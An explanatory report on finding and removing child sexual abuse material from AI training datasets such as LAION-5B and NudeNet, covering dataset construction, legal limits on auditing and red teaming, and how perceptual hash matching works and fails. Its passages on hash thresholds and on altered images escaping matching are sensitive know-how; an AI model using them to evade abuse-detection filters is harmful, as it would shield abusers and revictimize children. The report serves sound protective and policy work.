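# Auditing and scrubbing pretraining data for illegal content, and what it achieves downstream

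## What web datasets hold and why illegal content is removed

Auditing pretraining data for illegal content means searching the text or images first used to train an AI model for files that are illegal to hold or share. Scrubbing means removing those files. Developers need to do both because they collect billions of files from the open web, where some content is illegal. The best-documented case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used in training the image generator Stable Diffusion.

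### From web crawl to training set

LAION, a non-profit, released the LAION-5B dataset in 2022 so that outside researchers could study the kind of model that industry labs were training on private data. It also published its method, which makes LAION-5B a good example of how such datasets are built.

The raw material came from Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied pages of the public web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A recent one covers around 3 billion pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team's software read the code of these pages and picked out every image with alt-text, the short description a page's author can supply for readers who cannot see the picture. The alt-text became the caption. The method scales because nobody had to write new captions. By comparison, MS-COCO, an earlier dataset captioned by human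 annotators, has about 330,000 English pairs.

Roughly 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images. Automatic filters removed pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and possibly malicious files. The main filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an item's content so that similar items lie close together. The software discarded a pair if the embeddings of the picture and its caption were too far apart. Thiel, interviewed in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), gives the example of a picture of an ant with a caption that names a fruit. This step cut some 50 billion images to just under 6 billion.

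A filter of this kind doesn't check whether an image is legal, so an illegal image with an accurate caption passes it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes quality filtering, which is very common, from content filtering, which is rarer and is the only one of the two that could keep a particular subject out of a model. LAION did some of both. It used CLIP embeddings to look for illegal samples and remove them before release, and it scored the remaining images for sexual content. About 3% counted as sexual, and LAION left those in with a tag so that users could decide whether to use them. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that automated filters were "far from perfect" and recommended the dataset for academic research only. Checking every image by eye was not realistic, since Knowing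 Machines calculates that a person looking at each one for a second, full time, would need 781 years.

LAION published a list of 5.85 billion entries, each containing an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few automatic scores. LAION (2023) emphasised that the entries contain "no images", so anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset has to download the pictures from wherever they sit on the web.

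Many separate users store the pictures on their own disks. No central authority hosts them, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out, so correcting the list does not correct the copies. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30% of the addresses he checked in late 2023 were already offline, so someone who downloaded the dataset a year earlier may hold, and may have trained a model on, pictures that later auditors cannot retrieve.

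### How a model learns from captioned images

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description. Stable Diffusion, the design that Creţu and colleagues studied, has three parts. A text encoder turns the description into an embedding. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers and can expand such an array back into a picture. A denoising network sits between them and does most of the learning.

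During training, the software adds random noise to a compressed picture and has the network estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. It compares the estimate with the true noise and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times with other picture-caption pairs. When the words "red bicycle" often accompany pictures of red bicycles, a network that uses the caption makes smaller errors than one that ignores it, so the adjustments gradually tie words to shapes, colours and textures.

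To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise and a prompt, and the network removes noise until a picture remains. Creţu and colleagues write this as x = M(p, z), where M is the model, p the prompt, z the starting noise and x the finished image. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture.

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, so deleting a file from the dataset after training affects only models trained later. Developers also commonly train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder, so scrubbing one dataset does not change the data used to train those other two parts. Because the denoising network links words to visual features across many pictures, it can often draw a combination that no single training picture showed, an ability called compositional generalization.

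### Which content is illegal, and why the evidence is mostly about CSAM

Under US law, as Creţu and colleagues cite it, an image is CSAM if it shows "sexually explicit conduct" involving someone under 18. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world. For most other unlawful content, the offence is publishing or using it rather than possessing it.

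Non-consensual intimate images are sexual or nude pictures shared without the agreement of the person shown. Thiel found many of them in LAION-5B, and their legal status varies more between jurisdictions. They are also hard to audit for, because an auditor can seldom tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to publication, and sometimes cannot even tell whether the subject is an adult. Terrorist material is similarly difficult, because many countries prohibit spreading propaganda for a terrorist group, but the same footage can be lawful in a news report or an archive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the training data summaries that EU rules require from providers of general-purpose models include details about the removal of illegal content, a category broad enough to include all of these kinds of material.

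Nearly all the audit evidence nevertheless concerns CSAM, for practical reasons. Certain bodies have authority to receive, assess and list it. The main ones, usually known as hotlines, are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the United Kingdom and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). They keep fingerprints of images their analysts have assessed, and an auditor can compare a dataset with those fingerprints without opening any images. LAION (2024) received 16.2 million fingerprints from the IWF and C3P when it rechecked its dataset. Social media companies also share fingerprints of terrorist and intimate images, but mainly to moderate what their users upload.

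The other reason is that US technology companies have a legal duty to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, so some figures exist even for datasets that outsiders cannot inspect. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Amazon made hundreds of thousands of these reports in 2025 about data it had gathered for AI training. Google and OpenAI also found and reported potential CSAM in their training data, in far smaller numbers, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its own.

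All 380,000 reports that Amazon filed with NCMEC in the first half of 2025 came from matches between training data and a database of known CSAM showing real victims. The reports were filed under a "Generative AI" label, and some press coverage mistook them for evidence of a surge in AI-generated images, an error that Stanford CIS corrected.

### Three aims that need separate tests

Scrubbing a dataset can end the possession and spread of illegal files, spare the people in the pictures further harm, and limit what a model can generate. Discussions of dataset cleaning often treat these three purposes as one, although a scrub can achieve any of them without the others.

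Possession of illegal images is the most immediate concern for anyone who has downloaded a dataset. Thiel told 404 Media that a person with the full LAION-5B collection would "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. LAION distributed links rather than images, but users could download the images from those links. For this purpose, removal succeeds when no illegal image remains on the disk and no dataset entry links to one.

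Each further viewing of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) harms the people depicted again, and Rodriguez and colleagues use the word "revictimize" for this harm. Data protection law provides a separate legal basis for deleting the material. After talks with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION stated that anyone holding the CSAM data must delete it immediately under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers the erasure of personal data.

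The goals of protecting people and removing illegal files usually overlap, but not always. In 2024 LAION also removed links to pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information, although nothing in them was illegal. Amazon removed the suspect files before training but gave NCMEC almost no information about where they had come from. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable" because her staff could not trace the originals or work to get them taken down. Amazon's removal of the files may therefore have done very little for the children in them.

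AI companies tend to stress removing illegal content as a way to limit what a model can produce. In April 2024 ten of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, agreed to principles published by the child-safety organisation Thorn. One commitment is to safeguard training datasets from CSAM, because its presence is "one avenue" by which a model becomes able to reproduce it.

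Until the Stanford audit, PBS reported, researchers had thought that image generators produced abusive pictures of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography with what they had learned from harmless photographs of children. The audit showed that some models had also trained on actual child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering CSAM alone is insufficient, because models could still produce abusive pictures by combining what they learn from the other two sources.

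If every illegal file were removed, the developer would no longer possess unlawful material, and the dataset would no longer circulate images of anyone's abuse. A model trained on the remaining data might still be able to generate images of child sexual abuse, depending on what it learned from that data, which may include millions of legal pictures of children and of adult sexual activity. A handful of illegal files among billions would be a serious matter for the law and for the victims even if no experiment could detect their effect on the model.

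LAION's recheck of LAION-5B removed 2,236 links to suspected CSAM, while the 3% of entries tagged as sexual come to about 175 million. These figures do not measure how much each group contributed to any model's abilities, because a small number of images might matter more than its share suggests. Only testing the model could determine that. Amazon's statement that it was "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM is not such a test, since it depends on how hard anyone looked.

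### Measuring a filter's errors

Every method of finding target items in a large collection misses some of them and wrongly flags some non-target items. Suppose somebody has 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show a bicycle, and runs a program to find those 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No bicycle | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of target items that the method finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

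Precision depends strongly on how rare the target is. If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of targets in the collection, then precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). If the same program runs on 10 million photographs that still contain only 100 bicycles, it again finds 90 of them but also flags 99,999 other pictures. Precision falls below 0.1%, even though recall and the false positive rate have not changed. Illegal images are even rarer in a web dataset, so even a very low false positive rate can leave reviewers with an overwhelming number of harmless pictures to check.

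Many detection tools give each item a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that yields a high percentage of false positives, which is another reason not to treat its reports as a count of confirmed CSAM.

A better tool can improve precision without lowering recall. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. By that estimate, recall stays about the same and precision nearly doubles, because the new tool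 flags 52 images for every 100 the existing tool flags and finds about as many abusive ones among them.

Overall recall can hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that in OpenAI's published evaluation, the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If real datasets resemble the test images, a scrub that relied on this signal alone could protect Black children less than others.

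Precision is easier to check than recall, because people with the legal authority can review what a tool has flagged. Measuring recall requires knowing how many targets the dataset contained. Somebody had counted them in the bicycle example, and OpenAI could work with past cases from NCMEC, but nobody has such a count for a dataset scraped from the web.

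## What the law allows auditors to search, keep and test

Few people may legally view the images that a detection tool flags. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that NCMEC is the only US group with federal authority to handle CSAM. Researchers and developers therefore have to search for illegal images without holding or viewing them. The same laws also limit how they can test a finished model.

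### Possession and reporting in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, with no exemption for research. Section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code provides a narrow defence for a person who had fewer than three images, let nobody except law enforcement see them, and promptly destroyed or reported them. That might protect someone who finds a single image by accident, but not someone who has knowingly kept a scraped dataset containing hundreds.

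The word "knowingly" leaves the legal position of most dataset holders unclear. Thiel told Hendrix that the laws usually focus on something more intentional than holding a thousand illegal images among almost 6 billion, and that nobody is quite sure how they apply. An audit can increase a developer's legal risk, at least for a while, because once the developer has a list of confirmed matches on its own disks, it can no longer say it didn't know about them. A company that never looks may run less legal risk than one that looks and then acts slowly.

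*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that section 2258A separately requires platforms to report CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The duty applies to companies that provide communication or online computing services, and it doesn't require them to search for CSAM. An academic who finds a suspicious link is not ordinarily such a provider. The federal duty is therefore narrower than Thiel described to Hendrix when he said that anyone who ran across such material in LAION-5B would have had a legal obligation to report it. Academics still have good reason to report quickly, because the possession defence depends on prompt action.

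Under the REPORT Act of 2024, a provider that reports CSAM must also preserve the material in its report for a year. Investigators had struggled to pursue cases under the earlier, shorter period. A developer that scrubs its training data and reports what it found therefore can't delete that material immediately.

The law largely lets the company filing a report decide what to include. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, complained to NCMEC about the single "Generative AI" checkbox on its reporting form, which caused the confusion over Amazon's reports. Companies tick it for known images in training data, newly generated images and text prompts. In an update to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn says NCMEC replied that it is working on a more detailed system, but that the quality of reports will always depend on the information companies choose to give.

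### Auditing without holding the images

Thiel's audit of LAION-5B shows how researchers can work within these limits. He sent web addresses from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks images against fingerprints of known CSAM. The service fetched each picture itself, so Thiel's team at Stanford did not have to download any. When it reported a match, the team recorded the address and passed it to C3P, the Canadian hotline, whose analysts were allowed to view the images.

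The analysts confirmed or rejected each match and noted cases where they couldn't tell the subject's age. Their check mattered for the search as well as for the law. The team used confirmed examples to look for similar images, so a mistaken match, such as Thiel's example of a photo of a toaster, would have led them to search for the wrong images.

This arrangement makes every audit depend on an outside body. Thorn, which builds CSAM detection tools, faces the same constraint. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, the team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. Engineers normally improve a classifier by looking at its mistakes, but Thorn's engineers have to rely on their partners' descriptions of them.

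An auditor's own notes can also become a legal problem, because once a hotline has confirmed a list of addresses, that list is a directory of illegal images. According to Mai and colleagues, guidance from the US Department of Justice treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, takes the same approach in its guidance to online services and also applies it to links to CSAM. The aim is to stop offenders from avoiding the law by storing links or compressed files instead of pictures.

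Distributing only links, as LAION-5B does, therefore doesn't clearly protect a dataset's publisher from liability. It is still hard to say how a court would treat billions of links when a few thousand led to illegal images and the publisher didn't know which. Thiel told Hendrix that he wasn't sure whether it was legal to publish a couple of thousand such links, even to get them removed.

### What developers must disclose in the EU

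Stanford could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, and he argues for more transparency about training data. European Union law already requires some transparency.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary must follow a European Commission template, which includes a field for the measures they took to avoid or remove illegal content. The template's examples include blocklists, keyword filters and classifiers. A general description is enough, and providers need not reveal trade secrets, so a company can complete the field without stating how many items it removed, which hash lists it used or how much its methods probably missed.

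The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes into a little more detail. Its documentation form includes a description of any methods providers used to detect unsuitable data sources, and specifically mentions CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Regulators can request the completed form, but outside researchers see only the more general public summary.

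Neither document requires a developer to check its data against a hotline's list. Both would usefully let a regulator notice that a developer had no process at all, but they give outsiders very little information for judging whether a process worked.

### Whether a trained model counts as illegal material

In the United States, a model is probably not illegal to hold just because an audit later finds illegal images in its training data. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, reads the federal definition as covering visual depictions, which a model's parameters likely are not. He considers this a gap and wants Congress to extend the law to non-visual forms of CSAM, because a model can memorise training images and reproduce them.

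The rule about convertible data could in principle give a different answer, because software can turn parameters into pictures. Mai and colleagues doubt that a model is comparable to a compressed file, because the file corresponds to one image, whereas a model's parameters encode patterns learned from the whole dataset. They suggest the technical question is whether someone can recover a specific image from the model. In one experiment they cite, researchers looked for near copies of 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and found only 109.

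That result makes it hard to describe an ordinary image generator as a store of its training pictures. It is weaker evidence about the small add-on files that users train on a handful of images to specialise a model, because most memorisation research has not examined such files.

British lawmakers have largely avoided the question by focusing on a model's purpose. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence concerning "CSA image-generators". According to a UK Government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it covers adapting, possessing or supplying one, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence targets people who optimise models to produce CSAM and, according to the factsheet, "will not criminalise AI developers". A general-purpose model therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the developer failed to clean the training data and the model can produce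 illegal images. Laws in Texas and Tennessee also depend on the intent or design behind a system.

### Testing whether a model can produce CSAM

The most direct way to test a model is to ask it for illegal images, as a hostile user would. Developers call this red teaming. But if the model produces CSAM in response, the tester has created an illegal image.

As Mai and colleagues recount, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that free-speech protection extends to wholly synthetic pictures, except obscene ones and those showing a real child who can be identified. Congress responded in 2003 by prohibiting obscene depictions. Whether a picture is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or scientific value, so a tester can't tell from the picture alone. The tester also can't know in advance whether a model will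 produce the face of a real child.

Mai and colleagues find no US exemption, federal or state, that lets approved organisations test whether a system can produce CSAM. Mithani reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. Companies that signed Thorn's principles in 2024 committed to red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, although federal law offers them no protection for doing so.

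The UK has gone further, although its protection is not yet available. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, gave the Home Office's reasoning that companies either could not legally test for this material or faced significant legal risk in doing so, and so could not check whether their safeguards worked. Ministers first proposed a power to authorise testing for CSAM, then widened it to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

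The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and its testing provisions, sections 111 and 112, came into force on 29 June. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create a defence, through regulations, for people the Secretary of State has authorised, but it doesn't protect any tester by itself. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational, so a British laboratory that generates an illegal image during a test still can't rely on it.

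The statute lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a criminal offence punishable with a fine. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK Government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The defence could apply to many offences, including making or possessing indecent photographs of children and possessing an image generator built for abuse.

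Section 111 would be less useful to someone who only wants to clean a dataset. It covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology to learn whether the technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to do so. Searching a collection of photographs for illegal files doesn't naturally fit that description. The section could perhaps extend to inspecting the training data of a model under test, but the regulations would have to make that clear.

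Existing British law gives auditors only limited protection. A person charged with possession under the Criminal Justice Act 1988 can argue that they had a legitimate reason to hold the image. A court would decide this only after the person had been charged, so a researcher planning a project can't be sure the defence would succeed. The defence also doesn't cover making new images.

Section 111 lets authorised organisations test, but it does not require any developer to apply for authorisation. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory.

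### The dispute over a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability for doing a defined activity in good faith. Pfefferkorn is among the main advocates of a safe harbour for CSAM testing in the United States. She told Mithani that companies' testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face no such restraint. Rust-Smith said Thorn would like to do more red teaming and research on models, but holds back because it can't tell which parts are legally risky.

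This testimony from people who do the work is credible, but nobody has measured how many audits or tests the law has prevented. Few companies discuss the subject publicly, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Stanford still completed its audit without an exemption, and Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. The law seems to be the greatest obstacle for researchers who have no relationship with a hotline and for direct tests of image models, which have no equivalent of sending a web address to someone else's server.

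*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on AI companies to protect good-faith researchers who test their systems. A company can promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts, but it cannot exempt them from criminal law.

The main fear about an exemption is that offenders would pose as safety workers and use it as cover for generating CSAM. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's own employees and contractors, which would make an impostor's claim easy to check. It would also exclude independent researchers like those who audited LAION-5B, since Stanford was not working for LAION. The British approach, in which ministers authorise particular testers and can set conditions, could admit outsiders while keeping impostors out, but it causes delays, as it already has since June.

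Pfefferkorn says that some people in Congress also object to any protection for red teaming, because they see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. Gupta proposes strict liability for anyone who releases a web-scale dataset without vetting it. The two ideas are compatible, because a developer could be liable for failing to vet its data and still be protected while vetting it. Strict liability without that protection might lead organisations like LAION to stop publishing datasets, which would leave outsiders with nothing to audit.

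Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department could issue a public letter stating that it will not prosecute good-faith testing, much as it did in 2022 for security researchers who probe computer systems for flaws. In an opinion article that Newser summarised, Pfefferkorn notes that the 2022 protection came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries. A letter or an executive order would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts that these would work at scale.

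The US bill that deals most directly with training data is the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped datasets. Developers and data collectors who followed the framework would gain some protection from lawsuits over that work. They would lose that protection if they acted recklessly or with gross negligence, or if they broke the law against producing CSAM.

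The bill has large gaps as a safe harbour for auditors. It bars any "cause of action", a phrase that usually refers to civil claims, and doesn't mention the crime of possession. A developer could follow the framework carefully and still not know whether it might be prosecuted for the files it holds during the search. The protection also covers only those who build AI systems or specialise in preparing training data, so an academic auditor might not qualify. The bill doesn't address model testing. Legilist, a bill tracker, lists its latest action as referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

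OpenAI has asked for broader legal protection, which would benefit the company. *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that states protect good-faith efforts to detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence and carry out red teaming, but not negligent or reckless conduct. It also asks for clear federal protection for testing image models, in cooperation with the Justice Department. The federal protection matters most, because without it a tester who complied with every state law could still face federal charges.

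## Matching data against lists of known illegal images

The fingerprints that hotlines share with auditors are called hashes. To check a dataset, software computes a hash for each file and looks for it on the hotlines' lists.

Matching works because people copy the same images repeatedly. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images that year, and only 48% of them were unique. One child's images have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, the list held over 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

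### Exact copies and similar pictures

A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. MD5, a common one, computes a 32-character code from every byte of a file. For the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code is 9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6. Adding a full stop changes it to e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0.

*Dataset Collections* (2026), a paper on duplicates in medical image datasets, explains that this sensitivity is deliberate. It lets people check that nobody has altered a file, but it makes cryptographic hashes poor at finding copies that have gone through ordinary processing. When a website shrinks a photograph or saves it at a lower quality, most of the bytes change and the exact match fails, even though a person would see the same picture. The advantage is that two different files almost never share a cryptographic hash by accident.

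A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large text-to-image dataset, explains a popular one called pHash. The software converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then describes the result as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps only the 64 broadest. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1 and each weaker one a 0, which gives a 64-bit code. Compression and resizing mostly disturb the fine patterns, which the software has discarded.

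PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in August 2019, extends pHash with a longer, 256-bit code. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested it for the Australian Federal Police in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. They explain that PDQ also gives each image a quality score, which identifies images too uniform to produce a useful fingerprint.

Software compares two perceptual hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Hashes of unrelated pictures agree on each bit about half the time, so their 256-bit PDQ hashes differ in about 128 places. A pair counts as a match if its distance is at or below a chosen threshold. PDQ's developers suggested a threshold of 30 for a confident match.

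PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that Thiel used on LAION-5B, also matches pictures by appearance. Facebook, Twitter and Reddit have all used it, according to *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child exploitation cases. Much less is public about how it works. PhotoDNA is free, but Microsoft requires a licence agreement and mostly limits use to organisations that deal directly with such material.

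McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, call PhotoDNA the de facto standard for detecting CSAM and write that it appears to work from the edges in a picture. They couldn't readily obtain it, so they left it out of their tests. Most published error rates are therefore for PDQ and other open methods, and it's unclear how well they apply to PhotoDNA.

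### A re-encoded photograph, worked through

Suppose a website saves a photograph of a bicycle again at a lower quality. A crude perceptual hash could divide each version into eight squares, average the brightness of each square, and write a 1 for every square brighter than the median.

| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Median | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, original | 212, 198, 84, 131, 60, 127, 190, 41 | 129 | 11010010 |
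| Bicycle, re-encoded | 210, 199, 86, 128, 61, 129, 188, 42 | 128.5 | 11000110 |
| Cat on a sofa | 180, 90, 75, 200, 160, 50, 110, 170 | 135 | 10011001 |

The MD5 codes of the two bicycle files would be very different, so an exact search would miss the copy. Their perceptual codes differ in only two places, because re-encoding pushed two mid-grey squares across the median. With a threshold of 2, the copy matches the original. The cat's code differs from the original bicycle's in four places, so it doesn't match.

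Half of the squares always lie above the median, so when one drops below it, another must rise above it, and the bits flip in pairs. Dalins and colleagues saw this in real PDQ codes. After they converted images from one file format to another, about 95% kept exactly the same code and 5% had a code at a distance of 2 from the original, while none had a distance of 1.

Eight bits are far too few for real use. Only 70 different codes have four 1s, and 17 of those are within a distance of 2 of any given code, so about a quarter of all unrelated pictures would match the bicycle by chance.

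Longer codes make such accidents much rarer. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of different photographs from Flickr. The PDQ distances averaged 128 bits with a standard deviation of about 8, which puts a threshold of 30 roughly 12 standard deviations below the average. They also saved 250,000 photographs again at 30% JPEG quality, much as the website did in the bicycle example. On average, this changed between two and three of the 256 bits in a photograph's PDQ code.

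### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The Australian test by Dalins and colleagues is the best public test on real case material. It used 225,887 images from ten police investigations, and officers had reviewed every image and classed it as child exploitation material. With the threshold at 30, PDQ matched 99.96% of the images after a change of file format. It also matched nearly all copies shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side, but it missed many at 64 pixels and gave erratic results at 32.

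PDQ did much worse when the visible picture changed. After one intrusive alteration, which the team calls an extreme example, just over half of the copies fell outside the threshold, so deliberately altering a picture can defeat matching.

The 99.96% is therefore the recall for one kind of harmless conversion. It does not give the recall of an audit, because a web dataset contains untouched, re-encoded, shrunken and edited copies in unknown proportions.

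A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images. To recover the images that had changed most, Dalins and colleagues would have needed extra hashes for each picture and a threshold near 60, which they expected to slow searches and produce more false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of software that scans users' own devices, set PDQ's threshold higher, at about 83 bits. At that setting, 1% of harmless images matched something, which in LAION-5B would be more than 58 million images.

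A longer list also raises the chance of a false match, because software compares each picture with every entry. If an unrelated picture has a chance q of falling within the threshold of any one entry, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a list of N entries is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tracing media files, includes a setting at which one unrelated pair in 10 million matches. At that rate, about 70% of harmless pictures would match at least one entry in a list of 12.1 million, so an auditor with a long list needs a much lower false-match rate. As hotlines add hashes, a threshold that once gave a manageable number of false alarms may start to give too many.

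In the benchmark, perceptual hashes also gave some true copies and the best-matching unrelated pictures similar scores, close to the threshold for a match. Fingerprints from trained neural networks separated true copies from unrelated pictures more clearly.

Chance alone doesn't explain most false matches. In the Flickr sample, the closest pair of photographs differed by only 10 bits under PDQ, which would be essentially impossible if the codes were random. Those two may have been near copies, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates. But pHash can also match different pictures, because it identifies them by broad layout and overall colour. *MONET* shows it grouping together different objects centred on a white background, a kind of photograph that online shops publish in huge numbers.

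The police images in the Australian test showed a milder form of this problem. Some bits of their PDQ codes were more skewed towards 1 or 0 than in a mixed collection, probably because pictures of one genre tend to share features. Error rates measured on Flickr photographs may therefore understate the errors in a scraped dataset, especially for the legal pornography in it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on methods for establishing where media files come from, recommends manual review of potential matches, which very few people may legally do for CSAM.

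### The NudeNet check

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Its creator gathered them from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography sites. Starting in June 2019, anyone could download the collection from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a hotline, checked the collection in 2025. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P's analysts knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors.

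More than 120 of these images showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. C3P used image matching and then manual review. The total of 680 includes some images that were only suspected, so it is not a count of hash matches. It is also probably too low, because C3P did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about.

Roughly one image in a thousand was a problem, a far larger share than anyone has reported for LAION-5B. The sources probably explain much of the difference, because collecting sexual images in bulk from sites where users upload them, without checking anyone's age, is likely to bring in some images of children.

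By then, C3P found, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. C3P reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier.

A team that downloaded the images may still have illegal files on its disks, while a team that downloaded only the classifier has its parameters but probably no images. Some of the 250 works may only have cited the dataset, so 250 is not the number of laboratories that held CSAM.

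C3P sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, and the identified images are no longer available there. The removal doesn't delete copies people made in the previous six years. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, called the presence of known material in such datasets "largely preventable". That seems right for images of known victims, as long as a hotline had already listed the images when somebody checked the dataset. A check in 2019 might have found fewer images than the one in 2025 did.

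NudeNet complicates data cleaning because some developers use nudity detectors to remove sexual images from other datasets. A developer could carefully scrub its own collection with a classifier trained on images of abuse.

### Amazon's scan and the misread reports

In a much larger check during 2025, Amazon compared billions of items from the public web with hashes of known CSAM. It later told Bloomberg that it had deliberately used a loose matching threshold. Amazon removed all matches before training and reported them to NCMEC.

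Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and 380,000 in the first half of 2025. When NCMEC's half-year figures came out in July 2025, the *New York Times* reported 485,000 cases of AI-related CSAM under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Some months later, NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" without explaining how companies used the "Generative AI" checkbox. The claim also appeared in the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models.

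The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg's January 2026 story. At least 78% of the half-year total, which was Amazon's share, did not involve AI-generated images.

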